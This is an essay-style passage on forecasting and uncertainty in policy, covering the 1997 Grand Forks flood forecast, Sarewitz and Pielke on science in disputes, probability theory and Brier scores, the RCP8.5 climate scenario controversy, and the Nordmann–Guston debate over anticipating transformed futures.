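Residents criticised the Weather Service for failing to warn them accurately. The error came partly from the blizzard and partly from how forecasters converted the river's flow into a height. They used a curve drawn from past floods and had to extend it beyond any flow measured there. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* chapter breaks down a gap of about 3.8 feet between the height they derived from their simulated flow and the actual height. Unsteady flow in the very flat river accounted for 2 feet, bridges for 0.8 and an early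 peak that the model missed for 0.4. The analysts couldn't explain the other 0.6.

Pielke spread the responsibility more widely. He wanted the Weather Service to study and communicate its uncertainty, and local officials to depend less on forecasts. He also argued that the agency should not decide how much risk a community faces. The height of a levee depends partly on how much a city is willing to spend to avoid a small chance of disaster, and a hydrologist can't determine that. But a city can't choose its risk sensibly without some idea of the probabilities, so better forecasting was part of the remedy.

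The case shows how a single number can take the place of a decision about risk, even while people are working hard to act on it. It doesn't illustrate deferral, since the Army Corps of Engineers used the February outlook to justify $8 million of early flood protection. Crests elsewhere on the river were mostly within one or two feet of the outlooks.

Forecasters later changed their outlooks. MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported a 50 per cent chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo, upstream. It crested about two weeks later at a record of roughly 40.8 feet, which was consistent with that forecast. The shorter-range forecasts changed less. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, found that emergency managers still received single figures for the next four days, which could be wrong by several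 feet.

People misread probabilities too. In *Nine Fallacies of Floods*, Pielke explains that a "hundred-year flood" has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year, so a house in the flood zone has about a 26 per cent chance of flooding over 30 years. He then gives the chance over a century as more than 74 per cent, but it is actually about 63 per cent.

### Why more research can feed a dispute

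Sarewitz went further in 2004, claiming that science can make environmental controversies worse by producing sound facts. Nature is so complicated that researchers can produce a great many of them, and each side can choose the ones that fit its values. He calls this an "excess of objectivity".

Sarewitz's most detailed example is a dispute over genetically modified maize. In 2001 the ecologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported finding genes from it in native Mexican varieties. Critics who worked on engineering individual crops attacked the laboratory methods and dismissed the paper. Allison Snow, who studies how genes spread between plants, agreed that the paper's second half was weak but thought the first half was well supported. Sarewitz infers that a scientist's discipline can favour some values over others without any bribery or bad faith, because people who design crops think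 first about the intended benefits, while ecologists think first about unintended effects.

More research can also widen the known uncertainty. For over a decade, studies sponsored by the US Department of Energy estimated that water flowed at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year through Yucca Mountain, Nevada, a proposed store for nuclear waste. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the department dug a tunnel and found traces of Cold War bomb tests 300 metres down, so some water had got there in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then gave a range of 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Yet in July 2002 President George W. Bush signed a resolution letting the project proceed to a licence application, which Sarewitz attributes to Republican control of national politics. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and hydrologists did not settle that decision either.

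Sarewitz also gives an inside account of how scientists can protect the promise of certainty. From 2001 to 2003 he served on a National Research Council panel on climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or reduce warming. The panel's draft warned that there was "no guarantee" that further research would soon reduce uncertainty in climate projections. Reviewers objected, partly because the draft used "uncertainty" in several senses without defining them. They recommended cutting the discussion rather than adding definitions, and the panel learned that the report would not be published unless the discussion was cut. Even the title of the final version no longer included the word "uncertainties". This is one participant's account, but it is the most direct evidence he offers that scientific institutions have a stake in the exchange.

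His pessimism about reducing uncertainty through research now looks too strong. He noted that the usual range for climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for more than two decades. Research had narrowed the IPCC's likely range to 2.5 to 4°C by 2021, though this took about forty years and did not end the political dispute.

It is harder to show that research makes disputes worse. High stakes attract both research money and political opponents, so the two can grow together without either causing the other. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), a Slate article, observes that the climate controversy had become more bitter after 20 years and $25 billion of government research. But it also mentions a failed conference in Copenhagen, partisanship in Congress and errors in an IPCC report. Sarewitz's examples establish that research often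 fails to settle a conflict over values, but not that the conflict would have been milder with less research.

Sarewitz suggests a "quiet period" in which anyone who made a scientific claim in a public debate also had to declare their values and interests. His model is the disputed 2000 presidential election in Florida, which the courts settled in 36 days with a margin of 537 votes, although people still disagreed about the true count. But voters had agreed in advance on how to choose a president, and countries arguing about emissions have no equivalent of election day or a court whose ruling they all accept.

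### Tornado politics and abortion politics

Pielke's book *The Honest Broker* (2007) explains how to tell when science can settle a decision. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) presents his two examples, an approaching tornado and the abortion debate, as extremes. When a tornado is approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so information about its path largely determines what they should do. People who disagree about abortion want different things, and although a new study of fetal development might change a few minds, it could not settle how they should weigh a fetus's claims against a woman's.

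Pielke distinguishes four roles for scientists. A pure scientist publishes findings and leaves others to use them. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions, a role that works well in tornado politics. An issue advocate argues for one policy, while an honest broker sets out several and explains what each would do. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present their preferred policy as if it followed from the science.

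Grand Forks faced both kinds of politics. In mid-April 1997 it faced tornado politics, since nearly everyone wanted to keep the river out, and a more accurate crest forecast would have been extremely useful. Whether the city should have allowed houses so close to the river was a matter of abortion politics, a dispute about property, money and acceptable risk, and an official would be wrong to treat it as a matter of predicting the next crest.

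Even tornado politics involves some political choices. Forecasters who tell everyone to go to the basement can't help a family whose mobile home doesn't have one. Whether the town should pay for a public shelter is an ordinary political question that residents could debate without a forecast.

### Whether prediction causes the delay

Sarewitz and Pielke accept that short-term forecasts of floods and hurricanes have saved lives. Their criticism applies mainly to long-range predictions about complicated problems, especially where people disagree about the goal. It would be a mistake to use their work against weather forecasting, or to assume that a forecast is useless because its makers can't give an exact figure.

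A more serious objection is that politicians who cite uncertainty might have refused to act anyway. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Neither reason depended on doubts about climate models. In his own work on floods, Pielke argues that experts have long known how to reduce flood damage and that governments have never adequately followed their advice. If so, governments can neglect a problem for decades even when they aren't waiting for a prediction.

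Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain in 1980, and for much of the decade President Reagan's officials said they needed more research before requiring power stations to cut sulphur emissions. This is the substitution of research for political choice that Sarewitz and Pielke describe. But Congress passed a law requiring cuts in 1990, before the programme had published its final assessment. By then George H. W. Bush, who had promised action, was president, and George Mitchell of Maine had replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. The research had given opponents of cuts a respectable argument for waiting, but they lost when the balance of power changed.

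Sarewitz concedes that politicians might still do nothing if they could no longer point to the science. But they would then have to defend inaction on the basis of their own values and interests, and voters could judge them on it. Research can make delay easier for politicians who already want it. This claim is more modest than saying that prediction causes delay, and the evidence supports it better. Neither Sarewitz nor Pielke compares similar disputes with and without a large research programme, so it is unclear how much easier research makes delay.

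Forecasts have also prompted action. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Sarewitz considers this the most obvious candidate for a controversy that science resolved, but he gives much of the credit to other causes. Scientists had identified a single main cause of the damage, diplomats were receptive before the major scientific questions were settled, and the chemical company DuPont had invented alternatives, which gave industry a reason to support the change. These conditions made agreement easier, but without the chemists' warning, DuPont would have had little reason to look for a substitute.

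## Whether contingent futures can be given probabilities

The chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974 could explain how the gases would destroy ozone, but not how much they would destroy. Whether anyone could have given an honest probability for a particular amount depends on what they didn't know. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds from theory or from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where they can't. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, added ignorance and indeterminacy in 1992. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex added ambiguity, and in *Keep It Complex* (2010) he urged scientific advisers to stop treating every kind of doubt as risk.

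### Five conditions in one case

A company selling refrigerators in the 1950s faced risk when it set the length of its warranty, because it could estimate the chance of a breakdown from the repair records of thousands of earlier machines. It was also in a state of ignorance, meaning that it didn't know some of the things that could happen. Wynne (2019) points out in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* that the people who assessed CFCs, which were used as refrigerants, in the 1960s did not know that the gases rose into the stratosphere or what ultraviolet light did to them there, so they had no reason to ask about ozone.

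The 1974 warning replaced some of that ignorance with uncertainty in the narrow sense, where people know a harm is possible but not how probable it is. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, and in 1984 that they would destroy 2 to 4 per cent. There was also ambiguity, because people disagreed about which outcomes mattered. A doctor might think first about skin cancer, a manufacturer about jobs, and an Indian official about families who had never owned a refrigerator.

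The damage was also partly indeterminate, or contingent, because it depended on choices that people had not yet made and that better chemistry could not reveal. Governments might or might not sign a treaty, factories might cheat, and mechanics might let old gas escape.

In 1985 British researchers reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring, which no model had predicted. The models had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds, so scientists who thought they faced only uncertainty were also partly ignorant. NASA's satellites had measured the loss, but its software had flagged such low readings as probable errors.

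Wynne complains that officials and their advisers tend to reduce all five conditions to risk. At a public meeting in London in 2001, a member of one British advisory body asked the chair of another, which assessed genetically modified plants, whether ministers should be told that there might be "unknown unknowns". The chair would not discuss them unless someone said what they were. Nobody can put a probability on a harm that nobody has thought of. But Wynne also says people can tell when such surprises are more likely, for example when companies rush immature science to market, and that is already a rough judgement of probability.

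### What a good fit to the past shows

Where people do know the possible outcomes, they often take the probabilities from a computer model tested against past data. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that this test cannot show that a model of a natural system is true, because a false model might also match the data.

Suppose the pollution in a lake measures 10, 20 and 40 units in three successive years. One modeller thinks the pollution doubles every year. Another uses the formula 10 + 5*n* + 5*n*², where *n* is the number of years since the first measurement. Both models fit the data perfectly. For the next year they predict 80 and 70 units, close enough that a careless measurement might not distinguish them. For the tenth year after the first measurement, they predict 10,240 and 560.

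Oreskes argues in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science* that the problem arises because such models are open, meaning that something outside the model can always affect the result. Modellers may have left out a process that matters, their equations may be poor approximations, and their numbers may poorly represent what is in the ground or the air. A failed test can also mislead. If the earth moves round the sun, the stars should appear to shift between summer and winter. Sixteenth-century astronomers looked for this shift and didn't find it, and many rejected Copernicus because they wrongly assumed that the stars were near enough for the shift to be visible.

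Adding more processes to a model doesn't solve the problem. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox", in which a more realistic model is harder to test because each new part needs its own measurements and has its own errors. People may then trust the model more even though its predictions are less certain.

This argument is strong against certainty but weaker against probability. According to the 1994 article, matching observations can partly confirm a model. Oreskes later criticises long-range predictions that give a single definite outcome, and she notes that weather forecasters speak of a 20 per cent chance of rain. She also remarks that poker is an open system, because somebody may be cheating. If openness ruled out probabilities, it would rule them out in poker too. Openness does mean that someone has to judge how likely the model itself is to be wrong.

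### Probability as a degree of belief

Some philosophers and mathematicians think every probability comes from judgement. Frank Ramsey, at Cambridge in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti, in Italy in the 1930s, held that a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, as shown by the odds at which they would bet on it. On this view, no event is too unusual to have a probability, and Knight's distinction becomes one between beliefs based on a lot of evidence and beliefs based on very little.

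A person's degrees of belief must still be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives a 60 per cent probability to a flood this year and 60 per cent to no flood. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the river floods, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 in total, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever happens. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that people avoid sure losses of this kind only if their degrees of belief obey the ordinary rules of probability.

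People who refuse to give a probability still have to act. Suppose a river wall would cost $2 million and prevent $100 million of damage if a great flood came during its lifetime. A council that cares only about expected cost should build the wall if the chance of that flood is above 2 per cent. If it decides not to build, it is acting as though the chance is lower, even if nobody has mentioned a number. Jasanoff objects to value judgements that experts hide inside forecasts, but a defender of forecasting can reply that a council that decides without a forecast also hides a judgement.

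But the council's choice reveals its beliefs only to someone who knows its values. It might think the flood quite likely and care little about the tenants who live by the river. There is also evidence that people's choices are sometimes inconsistent with any probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black had less than a 1 in 3 chance. But the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black had more than a 1 in 3 chance.

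Ramsey's followers can say that these people are making a mistake. Others think it reasonable to prefer known odds, and would describe the belief about black with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. So the claim that any choice implies a probability holds only for people who follow the theory's rules. The claim is more convincing as advice on how to choose than as a description of how people do choose. The implied probability may also be inaccurate, since a person's beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still be wildly wrong about rivers.

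### Checking the forecasters

One way to test probability forecasts is to check their calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance occur. Good forecasts need to be calibrated, but a forecaster can easily achieve this without being helpful. If a river floods on one day in ten, a forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of flooding every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to have a flood.

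The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards people for telling the dangerous days from the safe ones. For a yes-or-no question, the scorer writes the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

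A perfect Brier score is zero, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Squaring the errors discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming 90 per cent raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as saying 50 per cent.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock used scores like this to test political experts. Over about two decades he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 of them, on matters such as elections, wars and economic growth. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Outcomes they had called impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory,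 but accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 he and his colleagues entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The top 2 per cent, called superforecasters, mostly kept their lead from year to year. They were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than ordinary participants were at 100 days. Careful people could therefore give informative probabilities to contingent events, even ones that depended on decisions presidents and generals had yet to make. However, most questions closed within a year, and the organisers had chosen questions with clear answers.

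Evidence about longer periods is thin and mixed. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Both subjects change slowly, which makes long forecasts easier. The results don't justify dismissing every 25-year forecast, or trusting one about a subject on which no one has a forecasting track record.

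### A hundred questions that all resolve "no"

Scores work badly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that result is:

- If the true rate is 1 per cent: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37
- If the true rate is 0.1 per cent: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The record favours the lower forecast by only about 2.5 to 1. Someone who initially trusted the two forecasters equally should now be about 71 per cent confident in the one who gave the lower forecast. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take a record of about 330 possible disasters, none of which happened.

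The Brier score also barely distinguishes a forecast of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the expected scores are 0.00990 and 0.00998 respectively. Yet for a disaster that would cost $10 billion, the first forecast would justify spending up to $100 million on prevention and the second only $10 million.

A good record on ordinary questions is limited evidence that a forecaster can judge rare events, because someone who can tell 30 per cent from 60 per cent may be unable to tell 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent. Engineers can improve their estimate of a rare event by splitting it into more common ones. They have seen few large dams collapse but many jammed gates and heavy storms, so they can estimate how often each occurs and combine the results. But they need a model of how dams fail, and their estimate excludes the risk from any cause they leave out. Estimates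 of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have the same problem, and fewer of the events that would lead to extinction have a record.

### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Emissions in 2100 depend on politics, technology and the growth of many countries, and nobody can check a forecast of them early enough for the result to be useful. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios, built with six computer models. It called them "neither predictions nor forecasts" and gave none of them a probability.

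Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that a sensible response to global warming requires some idea of how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the rest of the case, that if experts decline to provide probabilities, decision-makers will supply their own without the techniques experts use to control bias.

In July 2001 two climate scientists who wanted probabilities for future warming treated 35 of the 40 scenarios as equally likely. This seemingly neutral choice favours the stories for which the modellers happened to write more versions. Of the 40 scenarios, 17 belonged to one family, which described rapid economic growth. Weighting all 40 scenarios equally gives that family 42.5 per cent of the total, while weighting the four families equally gives it 25 per cent.

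Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), two of the scenario authors, had already replied to Schneider earlier that month in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was likeliest. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), including Sarewitz, developed the point in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They called climate change a case of deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They argued that experts' probabilities might describe the world badly, and that politicians would tend to believe whichever experts shared their values. They accepted calling one value for the climate's sensitivity less likely than another, because researchers can test that against temperature records, but they doubted that anyone could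 do the same for a century of economic and technological change.

Whether emissions scenarios should be given probabilities depends partly on who will use them. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, distinguishes people who must adapt to the climate from people who can change it. A port manager has almost no influence over the world's emissions, so he can take them as given, and he needs probabilities to decide how high to build a quay. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations* proposes a way to produce them for such planners. Governments negotiating a climate treaty, however, can influence emissions. If they drop the high scenarios because they expect strong cuts, and then conclude from the remaining ones that strong cuts are unnecessary, they contradict themselves. They could still ask how probable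 each amount of warming would be under each policy.

*Global-Change Scenarios* also supports Schneider's worry about users. Most later studies used only two or three of the 40 scenarios, partly because climate models are expensive to run. When developers offer three scenarios, users tend to pick the middle one and treat it as a confident projection, so many developers provide an even number.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

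The best-known misuse involved RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate modellers began using around 2011. The number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. According to *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, the designers wanted the four pathways to span 99 per cent of published scenarios, so the top one was bound to be extreme.

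The IPCC did not assign a probability to RCP8.5. Many people still called it "business as usual", and Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, observed that this label suggests a likely outcome if societies make no concerted effort to cut emissions. *Reassessing the RCPs* (2019), a post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, complained that most claims in the US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment rested on RCP8.5, and that readers could mistake it for the path the world was already on. The 49-foot figure at Grand Forks had also begun as a conditional projection and come to be treated as an unconditional forecast.

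The label affects how much a climate policy appears to achieve. A policy that holds warming to 2°C avoids 2.7°C of warming if the world is otherwise heading for 4.7°C, but only 0.9°C if it is heading for 2.9°C. An analyst testing whether a sea wall would survive severe warming can use the 4.7°C figure without saying how likely it is, but an analyst estimating the policy's benefits needs to give its likelihood.

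In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) accused climate science of failing to correct itself. They said its scenarios rested on an outdated picture of the recent past, and compared them to a line of cancer cells that researchers kept using after others had shown it was the wrong kind. Their strongest evidence concerned coal. In 2017, Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had found that a successor to RCP8.5 assumed a sixfold rise in coal use per person by 2100, although coal use per person had long been roughly flat (American Enterprise Institute, *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*).

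In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 by pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 per cent of it. This is weak support, because the four pathways had hardly separated by then, and a match over 15 years could not show which one the world would follow for the next 80. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters accepted in the same year that RCP8.5 was becoming implausible, but attributed this partly to climate policy. Pielke thinks it was never plausible. If Hausfather and Peters are right, the scenario may once have been a reasonable warning, and such warnings may have helped make it implausible. Settling the question would require knowing what emissions would have been without those policies.

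RealClimate adds that modellers replace their scenarios in every round of simulations and have always called the results "projections". This defends the modellers fairly well, but it is a weaker defence of the people who wrote "business as usual".

The new round of scenarios came out in April 2026. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that the old high emission levels had "become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the seven new scenarios give 1.6 to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the previous set. None of the new scenarios describes a world without climate policy. The medium one, which continues today's policies, reaches 2.9°C.

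Those are central estimates. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a notice from a consortium of modellers, says warming could still pass 4°C by 2100 under the new high scenario if the climate is more sensitive than expected. A temperature can therefore be plausible even if the emissions path that people associated with it is implausible.

President Trump announced in May that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) points out that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios, and had made no such admission. A year earlier, an executive order had already cited the previous administration's use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. Because RCP8.5 had no assigned probability, people could treat this extreme scenario as the expected one, and Trump could later treat its retirement as the failure of a forecast.

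Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities because, they say, researchers disagree about how to estimate them. But they describe a probability distribution without numbers when they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", call plausibility a subjective judgement, and expect people to find the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between.

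Pielke needs such judgements as much as they do. In *How Could the IPCC Make an Error this Large?*, he says the mistake was to ignore that nobody can predict the future, and suggests a little-used scenario with much lower emissions as a better baseline for 2023. He can only mean that this scenario is closer to where the world is likely to go. In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, Pielke (2026) goes further and calls the discarded scenarios "impossible futures", a more confident claim than Van Vuuren and colleagues make. His criticism of RCP8.5 can be correct, and on coal it probably is, but he is judging one forecast against another that he thinks is better.

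Schneider's remedy might not have prevented the error. China's coal use roughly tripled between 2000 and 2013, and experts asked in 2011 how likely RCP8.5 was could easily have given it a high probability. But they would have had to defend that 2011 estimate as coal use levelled off, whereas the label "business as usual" could stay in use for years without anyone having to say how likely the scenario was.

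## Whether a transformed future can be anticipated at all

The climate modellers who refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios still expect people to learn something about the coming century from them. But Alfred Nordmann argues that if a new technology would transform society, nobody can anticipate the result, however tentatively they describe it. His objection therefore applies to Guston's workshops as well as to forecasts.

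### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann first directed his critique at ethicists. By the early 2000s, the promise of nanotechnology had made it respectable to debate the ethics of immortality and mind-reading machines, although nobody could produce either. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes how many of these debates came to treat a remote possibility as an urgent problem. For example, a writer first supposes that engineers might one day connect brains directly to machines, and then says that we must protect ourselves against people who would use the machines to read our thoughts.

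Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone builds a mind-reading machine within thirty years, and a 50 per cent chance that employers would then use it on their staff. The chance that employers read their workers' minds is then 5 per cent. An ethics committee that discusses only what to do when this happens is in effect treating it as certain.

Trend lines make the slide easier. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words. The devices had managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, four years later. At "a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020. Speech at 150 words a minute comes to roughly 6,000 bits, counting five letters to a word and eight bits to a letter. The date then depends on what "similar" means:

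- If the speed keeps multiplying by 20 every four years, it reaches 6,000 bits a minute around the end of 2012.
- If it keeps rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, it takes more than 600 years.

Neither reading gives 2020. Nordmann himself complained that the minutes treated exponential growth, which had held for computer chips, as a standard for a different technology.

He also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Ethicists who worry about mind-reading have less time for deep-brain stimulation, which already uses implanted electrodes to alter patients' movements and moods, or for the radio tags and sensors that companies were putting into everyday surroundings. His advice to focus on technologies already in use has held up well, since most of the privacy disputes of the next fifteen years concerned phones, websites and cameras.

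In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who defend research on human enhancement, suggested that many of its opponents simply prefer the status quo, in this case existing human abilities. As a test, they proposed asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence whether it would be good to lower it, and if not, why the present level is the best. Nordmann replies that the burden of proof belongs on the people proposing a change, who should have to show that it is possible and worth having. He also rejects the idea that intelligence has a best level apart from the society people live in. His answer is reasonable, but Bostrom and Ord were right to ask opponents to explain their preference.

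### Sea levels and mind-reading

In 2014 Nordmann applied the argument to anticipatory governance itself and distinguished two senses of "the future". In the trivial sense, the future is a later moment in the world as we know it. Someone who says she will go to work tomorrow is describing her routine, and firefighters who train for a plane hitting a nuclear power station are preparing for something that could happen today. A future that is trivial in this sense can still be important. His main example is sea-level rise, which people can project from current trends and have every reason to act on.

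In a non-trivial future, a new technology has made the world different from ours, and people have grown used to it and changed their values accordingly. Nordmann's example is a society with mind-reading devices. These devices would require several scientific breakthroughs, so he denies that they are "emerging" in the way a tide rises. To predict their effect on privacy, we would also need to know how society will have changed by the time they arrive.

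Claims about the same subject can concern either the trivial or the non-trivial future. Nordmann says a claim about how far the sea will have risen by 2025 concerns the trivial future, but a claim that climate change will have become catastrophic by then concerns the non-trivial one, because anyone who makes it is announcing a new era of history.

He objects to treating an imagined world as something that will or might arrive, and to preparing for its effects, but he doesn't want people to stop imagining other worlds. They can describe a society with mind-reading devices and ask whether they would like to live in it, as readers do with a utopia, without assuming it is coming. They can also look at how earlier promises turned out. Someone assessing "targeted drug delivery", for instance, could study the history of "rational drug design".

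### Four reasons to stop trying

Nordmann's most ambitious argument is that trying to anticipate a transformed future is incoherent. To judge the effects of a transforming technology, people would have to know the society that will use it, but the technology will help to change that society in ways nobody can know now. This is convincing for some questions. Nobody in 1900 could have said how teenagers would feel about social media. But it doesn't follow that people can know nothing about a changed world. For example, if employers could read thoughts, they would learn the lowest wage each worker would accept, which would help them in negotiations whether or not people still cared about privacy.

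Nordmann's charge of paternalism is that we would be judging future people's technologies by our own values, when they will "obviously" judge them differently. A permanent ban on brain implants, passed because voters today find them creepy, would deserve this criticism. But present decisions will affect future people whether or not anyone considers them, and a government that buries nuclear waste cannot ask their permission. The charge also weakens Nordmann's first argument, because it assumes that future people will judge differently, which is itself a claim about a non-trivial future. He bases that claim on how people have changed before, and others can use the same kind of evidence to make their own claims about the future.

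Nordmann thinks it is hubris to want to steer history, which comes out of intentions, accidents and politics. He thinks people who try to solve Collingridge's dilemma by finding the right moment to intervene mistake history for something they can engineer. His objection is to claims of control rather than knowledge, so a modest forecaster could still be guilty of hubris. But people can try to influence a technology without claiming to control it. They still have to flip switches even though, as Nordmann himself observes, they can't be sure of the consequences.

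His remaining argument is that people lose some freedom when they regard a future as coming rather than as somebody's proposal. They can expect a coming future, prepare for it or perhaps try to prevent it, but they can turn down a proposal because they don't want it, without first working out whether it is possible. For example, residents who are asked how their town will adapt to driverless buses have already lost the chance to say that they would rather have more drivers. This argument does not depend on the other three, and would apply even if someone could describe the future perfectly.

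### Guston's answer

Guston denies that he is trying to see the future. *Anticipatory Governance in Practice?*, a chapter on nanotechnology policy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, quotes his 2008 definition of anticipation as building a capacity to respond to "unpredicted and unpredictable risks". On this view, anticipation is a form of practice, which can help even if the rehearsed event never happens. A hospital that rehearses for a flood may cope better with a power cut, because the staff have learned who can order patients to be moved.

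In the conference slides *Anticipatory Governance*, Guston (2011) says the aim of combining foresight, engagement and integration with laboratories is "reflexivity". This roughly means that the people developing a technology notice their own assumptions while they can still change course.

There is little evidence on whether such practice carries over to real decisions. Urueña (2022) defends foresight in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* but concedes that what participants learn from it has often been poorly monitored. The laboratory that refocused its work after one of Guston's workshops is an encouraging example, but it is only one case.

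Guston directs the charge about freedom back at the critics. In a passage that Nordmann quotes, he warns that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help perpetuate its injustices. If critics refuse to discuss future technologies, the companies and agencies that fund them will keep choosing them alone. Nordmann answers that experts who prepare society for new inventions strengthen the prevailing belief that social change starts in the laboratory.

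Guston and Nordmann accuse each other of protecting the status quo, by which Guston means the existing distribution of power and benefits and Nordmann means the influence of those who promote new technologies. In practice, their methods might differ little. If a firm proposed headsets that monitor factory workers' attention, both would want the workers to discuss it early. Guston's organisers might describe several ways the headsets could spread, while Nordmann would begin by asking whether anyone wanted them. The order matters because people who have already planned for the headsets may find it awkward to reject them.

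In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston addresses the complaints that nanotechnology is too vague to govern and that the public knows almost nothing about it. He also responds to critics who said that the programme's closeness to technoscience, the joint enterprise of science and engineering, made it complicit in that enterprise's hubris. In answer to the charge of hubris, he hopes to change where people discuss technology and to amplify the voices of those left out of others' descriptions of the future. He admits that this may not be a complete solution, but thinks it can help bend technoscience "toward humane ends".

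That is a good answer to the claim that he wants to control history, but a weaker one to the worry about closeness. The US National Science Foundation, a large funder of nanotechnology research, also funded Guston's centre, and Nordmann fears that scholars in this position lose their critical distance. Answering that fear would require examples of such a centre advising that a line of research should stop, and of people following the advice.

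### Other defences of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann's 2007 essay in 2008, calling speculation a red herring. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether that is a present problem, a likely one, or an unlikely one with severe consequences. She also argued that if they avoided speculative cases altogether, science would advance without ethical guidance.

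To illustrate her point, suppose that mind-reading at work, with its 5 per cent chance, would do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million. If a $1 million study now would reduce that by 1 per cent, it would prevent $5 million of harm on average. Nordmann might still be right about priorities, because the same money spent on the rules for deep-brain stimulation could prevent $20 million of harm. They would then have to argue about the figures, which might favour either of them.

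Nordmann could object that all of these numbers are invented. Roache answers his argument from scarcity well, but she largely sets aside his argument from incoherence, which claims that questions about transformed human beings are unintelligible. She says this problem arguably doesn't exist.

Such a calculation may miss some benefits. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can bring out values and raise questions that people would otherwise overlook. Nordmann can accept much of this, since he doesn't object to thought experiments themselves. He objects to treating them as preparation for something that is going to happen.

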